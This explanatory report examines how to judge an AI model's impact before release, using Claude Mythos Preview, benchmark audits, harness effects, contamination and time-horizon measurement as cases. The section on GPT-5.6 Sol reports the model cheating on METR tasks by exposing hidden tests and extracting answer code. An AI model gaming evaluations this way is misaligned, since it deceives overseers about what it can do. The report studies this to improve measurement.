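# Judging before release whether an AI model is transformative

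## The dispute and what "transformative" can mean

AI companies now publish test results for models that the public cannot use, and readers try to work out from those results how much difference a model will make. A prominent case is Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model (a program that reads and writes text, including computer code) that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The abstract of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that came with the model, reports a "striking leap" in scores on many tests over Claude Opus 4.6, until then the company's best model. It also states that Anthropic had decided not to make the new model generally available.

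Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be a large improvement over Opus 4.6. WaveSpeed's *What is Claude Mythos Preview*, a vendor's summary of the announcement, reports that its score rose from 80.8% to 93.9% on a software repair test and from 42.3% to 97.6% on the problems of the 2026 US mathematical olympiad. Anthropic held the model back largely because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software, and instead gave it to a small group of partners for defensive work. The only precedent the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz could name in *Claude Mythos* was GPT-2, an early text generator that OpenAI at first kept from the public and that turned out to be harmless.

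Some readers immediately took the scores as a forecast for the economy, and others took them as advertising. Both groups were reading the same documents, and hardly anyone in either had used the model. Officials, investors and heads of security are in much the same position with any such announcement, and they usually have to make a decision before any effects have had time to appear.

### What the published numbers are

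A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The software test above, SWE-bench Verified, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. The model writes a change to the code for each problem, and the score is the percentage of problems for which the change passes automatic tests. A score of 93.9% doesn't show how much of a programmer's job consists of such repairs.

A benchmark scored in percentages also stops separating models once they come close to 100, which people in the field call saturation. This happened with a set of automated research tasks that Anthropic once used to show that its models could not do serious AI research. Mythos Preview, like the models just before it, passed the thresholds for top human performance on every task. Anthropic concluded that the set no longer gave any evidence that a model falls short.

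A capability index is an attempt to get round this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. The statistics come from the design of school examinations, where the method goes by the name of item response theory. Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and the fitted score is

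score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives 50%. With a set to 1, a model whose capability is 2.2 units above the difficulty scores 90%, and one 4.4 units above scores just under 99%. The first 2.2 units add 40 percentage points and the next 2.2 add only 9, so raw percentages make progress near the top of a benchmark look slower than it is. The method can also give comparable values to two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests.

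Anthropic keeps its own version, the AECI, which draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Its values are not comparable with Epoch's public ones. The value for Mythos Preview, which readers care about most, is also the least certain, because most of the benchmarks are too easy for it and few are left that could measure it precisely. A unit of the index has no meaning outside the tests, so nobody can tell from the index alone what a hospital or an accountancy firm would do with a model that scored ten points higher.

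The time horizon comes closer to ordinary work. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced it in 2025. Its researchers time skilled people on computing tasks that take from a few seconds to many hours, then run the model on the same tasks. They fit a curve of the model's success rate against the time people needed. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is several times shorter. Many readers misunderstand the unit, which is the time a skilled person needs. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It might need ten minutes for each, and the figure does not mean that it can work unattended for an afternoon. Nearly all of the tasks also have a clear goal and an automatic check, unlike much office work.

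### Internal use, restricted release, public release

A model can pass through three stages of deployment. During internal use, only the developer's staff work with it. In a restricted release, the developer gives selected outside organisations access, usually under conditions. In a public release, anyone who signs up or pays can use it.

Anthropic was concerned that an early version of Mythos Preview might damage internal systems, so it reviewed the model for 24 hours before opening it to staff on 24 February 2026. Six weeks later it released the model to organisations that maintain important software, for cybersecurity work only. Anthropic did not plan to release this model publicly, but the launch statement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, said the eventual goal was to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale" safely. In June the company split its next generation in two. *Behold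 Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that selected partners got Claude Mythos 5 and paying customers got Claude Fable 5, a version with extra safeguards. The scores that people argued over in April were therefore for a different model from the one the public eventually used, so a prediction about "Mythos" is ambiguous unless it specifies the model.

An unreleased model can still have effects. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview extensively in their daily work. When Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive the model made them, compared with having no AI help, the answers varied widely and averaged around fourfold (a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very high answers). These are impressions from people whose employer built the model, and some employees' early impressions were overstated. In the first weeks, several credited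 the model with major research contributions of its own. In each case, the follow-up found a real but smaller contribution, or found that a person had specified the approach. Even a fraction of the reported productivity gain would have affected AI research well before any customer saw the model.

Anthropic later changed its rules because of this possibility. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters story of 30 November, reports that staff must now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. In the post describing this policy, chief executive Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would be pointless if a model's effects began only with its public release.

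### Three readings of the same announcement

Rob Wiblin (2026), in *How scary is Claude Mythos?*, drew the boldest conclusion from the April documents. Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, reasoned from the past link between capability and usefulness. Averaged over many tests, earlier Claude models had improved along a nearly straight line, and Mythos Preview had advanced more than twice as far as that line predicted. Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $9 billion at the end of December to $30 billion three months later, which he took as a fair proxy for how useful Opus 4.6 had become in real work. If the link held, he argued, Mythos would have a far larger economic effect than any earlier model once people could buy it. He thought Anthropic's revenue could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

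This argument's main strength is that it uses the only evidence available at the time. Any early judgement extrapolates from something, and in the past, models with better scores have been used more. Someone who rejects the extrapolation should be able to explain why this model would be an exception.

There are some reasons to think it might. One company's revenue over one quarter is close to a single observation, and Opus 4.6 came out only in February, so part of the growth preceded it. Revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and how much computing capacity a company has to sell, and if the company sells below cost, revenue overstates what customers would pay at full price. More generally, a link that held for small steps may not hold for a large one, particularly if the limit on usefulness shifts from the model to the people around it. Wiblin stated his "if" openly, but readers tend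 to remember the conclusion without it.

Independent evaluators, including METR and the UK government's AI Security Institute, accept that people can judge a model before release, but they want more than the developer's table of scores. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025, it based its conclusions about risk on its own time-horizon measurement and on OpenAI's answers about how it trained the model. The UK institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, builds simulated computer networks for models to attack and runs experiments with human participants.

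METR and Epoch AI both tested Mythos Preview before its release. The system card also describes a test by an unnamed outside partner that illustrates what evaluators can add. The partner gave the model a machine-learning problem whose solution had not been published, so the model could not have memorised it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview rediscovered four of the five key insights, while Opus 4.6 had found two, and that an experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to find the same four. The researchers who wrote the problem also read the model's working, which showed things that readers could not have learned from the score alone. They saw competent debugging, but also poor judgement about which ideas were good, too little testing of hypotheses, and overconfident conclusions. They added that the problem probably favours AI because it was unusually easy to check,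 but that the tight time limit worked against the model.

Anthropic also relied on evidence beyond scores when it decided in April that Mythos Preview did not dramatically speed up AI research. Its main reason was that staff had used the model every day and did not find it close to replacing a research scientist. The company admits that outsiders can hardly check such a judgement. Evidence of this kind is richer than a percentage, but its weakness is that it depends on access the developer grants and on the impressions of people the reader cannot question.

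Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology for a general audience, would make the conditions stricter. In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, he argues for discounting company claims almost entirely until somebody independent has verified them. Wiblin saw a leap, but Newport saw steady progress in a gain of about sixteen points on a cybersecurity benchmark. His post also unintentionally shows why independent checks need careful reading. It cites tests in which small, cheap models found the same flaws as Mythos Preview, but a commenter pointed out that the testers had given those models the faulty piece of code. Independent verification, which can happen before a public release, would satisfy Newport. He does not ask anyone to wait for economic data.

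Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree most with Wiblin. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) distinguishes the invention of a method from the development of products that use it and from the adoption of those products, which they expect to take decades. A benchmark is mostly evidence about the first step. Their example is the American bar exam, on which OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored among the top tenth of candidates. The score was very weak evidence of whether GPT-4 could practise law, because the exam tests knowledge of the subject and lawyers spend most of their day on other things.

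Some people have named a specific growth rate to watch for. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025 that companies' announcements of AI milestones were a form of benchmark hacking, and that his own benchmark was the world economy growing at 10% a year. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon have a bet on American productivity growth. Brynjolfsson, the optimist, wins if productivity in private business outside farming grows by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Otherwise, Gordon wins.

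The case for waiting for economic data is strong, because nobody can tune a model to the national accounts as they can to a benchmark. Output and employment figures also reflect what benchmarks leave out, such as the hours people spend checking answers, the firms that never reorganise, and the customers who cancel after a month. But these figures arrive late and don't separate the effects of AI from other causes. If Brynjolfsson wins his bet, people will still dispute how much of the growth came from AI. GDP figures also could not have shown what was happening inside Anthropic in March 2026, when its staff had Mythos Preview and its customers did not.

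The underlying factual disagreement is about how closely usefulness follows capability, and nobody can settle it by reading a system card more carefully. Much of the rest of the dispute comes from people talking about different things. Wiblin meant what one product might earn soon after launch, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor were describing a whole economy over decades, so they could both be right.

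### Definitions under which a claim can fail

A claim that a model is transformative should name a domain and the size of the change. To be useful to whoever has to judge it, the claim also needs a threshold, a date and something people can observe.

Holden Karnofsky, of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set the most demanding standard in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016). AI is transformative if it brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. He knew this was loose and added more concrete versions. In one, AI systems can, without help and at roughly the cost of employing people, do the tasks of most full-time jobs that existed in 2016, or of jobs that accounted for more than half of the world's wages. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross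 Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone objected that writers were using one word for changes of very different sizes. They kept "radically transformative" for changes on Karnofsky's scale, used "transformative" for a practically irreversible change across most important areas of life, and used "narrowly transformative" for the same kind of change within one domain.

The natural measure for the industrial-revolution standard is the growth of world output, now around 3% a year. Nadella's 10% is the lower threshold. Tom Davidson, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used 30% in a 2021 report on what he called explosive growth. At 3% the world economy doubles in about 23 years, at 10% in a little over 7, and at 30% in under 3. Recoveries from recessions also produce high quarterly figures, so a careful claim would require the rate to last for several years. Such a claim can be proved wrong,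 but only slowly, and nothing that happens before a public release can confirm it.

Karnofsky's wage-based definition, by contrast, concerns what AI systems could do, whether or not anyone employs them, so a model could in principle meet it before release. Testing this would mean trying the model on a representative sample of the world's paid tasks, at a known cost, and nobody has done anything close to that.

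A change of regime in one field is a smaller but more useful claim, because the things we can measure change faster. In cybersecurity, for example, the number of serious flaws that people find in major software could jump and stay high, or attackers could begin to exploit flaws hours after disclosure instead of weeks. "Regime" implies that the old state does not come back, which is Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's condition of practical irreversibility, so a burst of discoveries followed by a return to normal would count against the claim. Some delay in the evidence is still unavoidable. Wiblin notes that Anthropic could describe only about 1% of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found, because the software's owners had not yet repaired the others.

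The last domain is AI research itself, for which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the most exact definition of the three. The policy, in effect since 8 July 2026, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, and it sets capability thresholds that call for stronger precautions. A model can reach the threshold for AI research in two ways. The first is being able to fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has two conditions. Anthropic must "observe or expect double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared both with the rate it would expect without significant AI contributions and with the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated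 research or engineering, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend would probably lead to still greater acceleration if it continued.

A footnote explains what doubling the rate of progress means. If, in a normal year, developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective scale grows 9-fold. Doubling the rate fits two such years of progress into one, and because the gains multiply, effective scale grows 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Doubling the 9 to get 18 would set the bar far too low.

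Doubling overall progress is also different from doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the policy could be read either way, and Anthropic (2026) says in its log of policy changes that it amended the text in April to exclude the productivity reading. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas at scale, so if they work faster, they soon end up waiting for it. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic estimated that the fourfold productivity gain its staff reported would less than double overall progress, and that doubling progress through productivity would take a gain roughly ten times as large.

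The threshold has two weaknesses as a test: Anthropic itself decides whether the threshold has been met, and the words "or expect" allow the company to base that decision on a forecast. It has since done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic bases its determination on future models rather than on observation of current ones. Removing those two words and recording the baseline rate in advance would make the claim falsifiable. The evidence would then lag by at least one model generation, because a model's contribution to AI research becomes visible only in later models. Much of that evidence exists before any public release, but inside the developer.

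Claims that a model is or is not "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) do not help here, because people define the term in ways that hardly overlap. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A 2023 paper from Google DeepMind, *Levels of AGI*, already placed that year's chatbots on its lowest rung, "emerging" AGI. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Even an agreed definition would describe only the system and leave open what changes, by how much and when.

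| Claim | Observable | Threshold | Expected delay | Visible before public release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic change on the scale of the industrial revolution | Growth of world output | 10% a year (Nadella) or 30% (Davidson), for several years | Years to decades | No |
| Karnofsky's version with wages | Share of 2016 wages that went to tasks AI can now do unaided at similar cost | More than half | None in principle, apart from the time that testing takes | Yes in principle, through tests on real work |
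| Change of regime in cybersecurity | Confirmed serious flaws in a fixed list of software, or the time from disclosure to first attack | A multiple of the earlier trend that lasts | Months to perhaps two years | In part, during a restricted release |
| Doubled pace of AI progress | Gain in aggregate capability per year over successive models | Two baseline years of progress in one, with automation as a plausible cause | At least one model generation | Yes, but mostly inside the developer |

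### A launch claim, rewritten

In the system card Anthropic calls Mythos Preview "a step-change in vulnerability discovery and exploitation". As a description of how the model did in the company's own tests, that may be fair. Many readers took it as a claim about the security of the world's software, and as such it cannot fail, because no number of flaws would be too few. One testable version runs as follows:

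> Between 7 April 2026 and 6 April 2027, the maintainers of twenty named open-source projects will confirm at least four times as many high-severity vulnerabilities as in the twelve months before, and will credit AI systems with finding at least half of them.

Someone has to choose the list of projects before the counting starts, or a supporter will pick the twenty with the most dramatic results. The maintainers confirm the flaws because AI systems also produce plausible reports of flaws that do not exist. A full year leaves time for repairs and disclosure. The factor of four is a judgement, and the right number depends on the existing trend. Newport points out that Anthropic had credited the earlier Opus 4.6 with finding more than 500 exploitable flaws, so a doubling might only continue that trend.

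The rewritten claim also gives up naming Mythos Preview. It credits "AI systems" instead, because Anthropic gave its partners a successor within a few months of the launch, and maintainers could not reliably tell which model had produced a given report. The claim also covers only the discovery of flaws. Whether attackers or defenders gain more from them is a separate claim that needs its own measure, such as the share of those vulnerabilities exploited before maintainers shipped a fix.

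## Checking that a reported score is sound

Even a carefully worded claim about a model is usually based on a score in a launch post. That score depends on which version of the model the testers ran, the software and budget they gave it, the tasks they chose, and what they counted as a success. Launch posts put most of these details in footnotes, if they include them at all. The details are worth checking before interpreting the score, because any one of them can change it about as much as a new generation of models does.

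### Who ran the test

Developers run most of the tests whose results they publish at launch. R&D World's *Benchmark Snapshot* (2026) counted Claude Mythos Preview ahead of the best competitor in 17 of 18 comparisons, with a median lead of 13.1 points, but noted that all the figures came from Anthropic and that nobody had independently verified them. The figures may well be right, but a developer chooses which benchmarks to print, which settings to use and when to stop adjusting them, and it has a commercial interest in each choice. The clearest sign of a problem is a much lower score from an outside run. Another is a figure that changes after publication.

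In September 2026, scores changed in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch post for its new flagship model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Fortune compared archived copies of the post and found five altered metrics. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and later back to 4.2%. A mathematics score for Claude Fable 5.1, a rival model from Anthropic, fell from 87.8% to 78% and then settled at 83%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points.

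That is a fair defence, and readers can test it if they know how many items the benchmark has. For a score p on n items, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the true rate usually lies within two standard errors of the measured one. For a rate of 4.2%, the margin is about 1.8 points with 500 items and about 4 points with 100. With 100 items, a change from 4.2% to 2% could easily be chance. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford University, found that OpenAI's system card omits the number of items.

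Outside testers are better placed, but their independence also needs checking. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that Epoch AI created and administers. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledges that OpenAI commissioned the 300 core problems, owns them, and can see the problems and solutions except for a holdout set. According to The Decoder, a news site, this connection came to light only on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score of 25.2%. OpenAI's access to the answers does not prove that it misused them, but it does make a result on the holdout problems stronger evidence than a result on the others.

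### Which version of the model: o3

The record belonged to o3, which OpenAI previewed that December and released in April 2025. The released model was different from the preview, though both were called o3. ARC Prize, a non-profit organisation whose ARC-AGI benchmarks consist of puzzles that are easy for people and hard for AI, tested both on its first benchmark, ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that the preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the released model scored 41% at its low effort setting and 53% at medium.

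At the high setting, the released o3 answered only 37 of 100 tasks and got 82% of those right, which looks close to the preview's score. ARC Prize refused to rank the result because the model tended to return answers to easier tasks first, so the 37 were not a fair sample. Any score that covers only completed tasks can be skewed in this way, and readers can detect the problem only if the tester reports how many tasks the model failed to finish.

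The drop on FrontierMath was just as large. *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025) reports that Epoch AI measured around 10% for the released model. This comparison is not as well controlled as the one on ARC-AGI-1, where both models attempted the same tasks. Epoch, quoted by Business Ghana, pointed out that the December figure might come from an older set of 180 problems, whereas its own test used 290.

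OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the released o3 was a different model from the December preview, used less computing power for each answer, and was tuned for chat and other products. It also said that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. None of this makes the December scores false, and ARC Prize had verified its own, but they were for a system that customers never got. The scores held up better as a forecast for the field, since OpenAI now lists five models at 97.5% or more on ARC-AGI-1.

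To know whether a score applies to the released model, a reader needs the developer to name the checkpoint it tested (a saved state of the model during training) and say whether it will release the same one. In 2025, critics accused Meta of publishing Llama 4 results from an internal build. This information also matters for the cyber tests of Mythos Preview, which covered early and later versions.

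### Harness and budget: GPT-6 Astra

A harness is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions during a test. It can greatly affect the model's score, and the best-documented case is GPT-6 Astra on ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. In this benchmark, a model plays unfamiliar two-dimensional games without instructions and has to work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people, so 60% does not mean that it won 60% of the games. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public ones.

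ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports runs with two harnesses on games that the organisation keeps off the public list. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that get too long, which developers call compaction. ARC Prize ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which sets how much the model works on a problem before it acts.

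| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

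Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and no reasoning effort, 34 points higher than at full effort on the Standard harness, and at a lower cost. Limited memory seems to have lowered its Standard score far more than limited reasoning did.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the mechanism five weeks before the launch. OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had done badly on the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, and Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that ChatGPT and its coding product Codex both use these settings, so a test without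 them measures something customers do not use.

ARC Prize responds that a shared, minimal interface allows a fair comparison between companies, and that a future AGI should be able to solve the games through that interface. It now publishes both the Standard score and the adapter score. The Standard score is the right one for comparing Astra with another model, and the adapter score is probably closer to what a customer would see in a product built on Astra.

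OpenAI's launch table mixed scores from different harnesses. It listed 99.9% for Astra next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and mentioned Astra's different harness only in a footnote. The Next Web, which admitted repeating the comparison in its own launch coverage, points out that Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is 62.7% for Astra with 7.8% for Sol, which is still a very large gain. Opus 5 may also be much closer to Astra than the table suggests. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% for Opus 5 with its own harness, though the vendor's figure is unverified.

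The budget also needs checking, because taking the best of several runs raises a score even if nothing else changes. OpenAI states that its scores are the maximum at any effort level. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* notes that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize lists 98.6% at max effort and 99.9% at high, so OpenAI probably just switched to the higher score. The choice made little difference here because the adapter scores all lie within about three points of each other, but on the Standard harness they differ by 45 points.

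OpenAI claimed that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3", and its president, Greg Brockman, told a news conference that people might look back on it as the moment AGI arrived. ARC Prize accepted the score and called Astra a step change. With the adapter, at max effort, the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. But ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike the real world. When it launched the benchmark, it had warned that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI.

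OpenAI's own table also includes a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, on which Astra scores 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Readers who looked only at the headline benchmark missed this small difference, and Live Science presents it as contradicting OpenAI's figures even though OpenAI had published it.

### Faulty tasks

Even with the right model and a fair harness, the tasks may be broken. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the software repair test on which Mythos Preview scored 93.9%. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems, out of 500, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%).

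The most common fault is that the automatic tests require a detail that isn't in the problem description. For one bug, the tests require a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. In other cases, the tests cover more than the description does. One description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests also check fixes for two other bugs.

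A model that solved every sound problem and none of these 82 would score about 84%. Mythos Preview failed only about 30 of the 500 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the faulty ones. OpenAI calls such problems extremely difficult or impossible, even for the most capable model or person. The model may have inferred the missing details from the surrounding code, which would be a real skill, or it may have reproduced them from its training data.

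OpenAI at first recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents and a researcher together judged 200 tasks (27.4%) broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 (34.1%) broken. Some of these faults raise scores instead of lowering them, because the tests check too little and let incomplete repairs pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the problem the engineers named most often.

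These faults can raise or lower a score, so adding or subtracting a fixed amount won't correct a published score. Comparing two models on the same faulty test is safer than relying on either score alone, provided neither model has seen more of the answers than the other.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions or answers are in a model's training data. SWE-bench is especially vulnerable because its problems and solutions come from public code. To check for contamination, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of problem descriptions. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Flash produced both when given only the problem's identification number.

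OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, gave a subtler example. The tests for one problem required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not mention. In its working, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software's makers had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and predicted that the hidden tests would check for new behaviour.

In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic checked whether the model had memorised solutions. A Claude model compared each repair with the original and estimated the probability that Mythos Preview had memorised the answer. It gave more weight to copied code and distinctive comments than to similarities that any competent programmer would produce. Anthropic then removed the suspicious problems, using a range of thresholds. If memorisation explained the model's lead, the lead should shrink as the filter becomes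 stricter. According to *Benchmark Contamination*, an online summary of the card, Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold on all three SWE-bench variants analysed.

This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence against the kind of recall GPT-5.2 displayed, because a model can remember the name of one parameter and write the rest of the code itself. A developer's own model also did the judging. Mythos Preview also leads Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, by 77.8% to 53.4% (*Section 6* of the same summary), so its lead does not depend on one test, though SWE-bench Pro has its own faults.

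Anthropic tested models on altered versions of the questions in CharXiv, a benchmark about scientific charts. A model that had memorised the originals should do worse on the altered versions, but every model tested did slightly better. Anthropic could not construct equally hard variants for MMMU-Pro, another benchmark that uses images, and left its result out of the card.

Testing a model on new tasks is the most convincing check. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from the previous three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, and Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder to exploit, so earlier exposure may not explain the whole drop. Still, Astra's perfect score was a poor guide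 to its performance on new flaws, although Astra still outscored Sol.

### How success was scored: GPT-5.6 Sol

A model can also get the right result in a way the testers did not intend. METR (2026) found this when it measured the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Sol sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or broke the rules of a task, which METR calls cheating. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with its usual harness.

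Its standard rule is to count such attempts as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

Each rule has a flaw. A model that cheats on a ten-hour task might have been able to do it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate what the model can do. Counting it as a success gives credit for finding the answer instead of doing the work. Leaving it out can remove important data. Sol had cheated on several of the long tasks that mattered most, so METR had no data for them. The problem gets worse as the cheating rate rises, so applying one rule to every model on a graph can still be less fair to some than to others. METR considered none of the three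 figures robust. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, supplied by OpenAI, to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models.

Most published scores come with only one scoring rule. METR launches six runs for each task, uses language models and keywords to search them for cheating, and has several people review the suspicious ones, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A benchmark score without such a review may include the kind of success METR rejected. The firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after it found models copying solutions from the projects' change histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

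### Saturation: Mythos Preview

GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is close to saturation. In OpenAI's Astra table, six models from three companies score between 92.6% and 96.0% on it. A time horizon has no fixed maximum, but it can also saturate because a test suite contains a limited number of long tasks.

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its 50% time horizon at "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the confidence interval as 8.5 to 55 hours and explains that it is so wide because only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take a skilled person 16 hours or longer. To find where the success rate falls to 50%, METR needs enough tasks on which the model begins to fail. With only five at that length, one faulty or unusually easy task can shift the estimate. METR had already increased the number of tasks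 of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 when it enlarged the suite in January (METR, 2026).

"At least 16 hours" is thus a lower bound and can't be treated as a measurement when calculating a growth rate. Rankings at this level are also doubtful. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* calls Sol's 11.3 hours less impressive than the result for Mythos, but Sol's interval of 5 to 40 hours mostly overlaps with Mythos's 8.5 to 55. METR says that the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the best public ones, though it can't measure the difference precisely.

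### What outsiders cannot check

Outsiders can find some of these problems in published material, such as a footnote about the harness or an audit. But without access to the model, they cannot repeat the run or confirm which checkpoint produced the score. They also cannot see how many settings the developer tried before choosing one to publish, search the training data for test questions, or read the records of individual runs for signs of cheating.

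Private test questions reduce contamination but make scores harder to interpret. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, an online essay, describes a hypothetical new model that raises the FrontierMath score from 30% to 60%. A reader who cannot see the problems cannot tell whether the model has learned much harder mathematics or only solved more of the problems that turned out to be easy. The essay's only solution is to wait for the release and try some problems on the model, which does not help anyone who has to judge it before then.

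Evaluators with early access can do much more, but on terms the developer accepts. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information. It also says the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

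METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 of its model evaluation reports and marks 12 as partnerships. METR takes no payment for them, though companies have provided access and free use of their models. The three reports without company involvement all concern models from DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese developers that let anyone download their models. Outsiders can evaluate a closed model before its release only if the developer agrees.

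## Measuring how far a gain departs from the trend

Even a score that passes these checks is hard to judge on its own, because almost every new AI model for years has improved on the last one. In launch posts, developers usually report the gain over their previous model but not how much time had passed or how fast competitors were improving. Comparing the gain with a trend accounts for both. The comparison needs a scale that is not capped at 100%, and the best public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

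### How the index combines benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the index, partly to detect sudden accelerations in AI progress. The method starts with a table of scores that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. Most cells are empty because nobody runs every model on every benchmark. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the item response formula introduced earlier, which predicts a model's score on a benchmark from the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty and steepness (which Epoch calls the slope). Epoch publishes the capability as the model's ECI.

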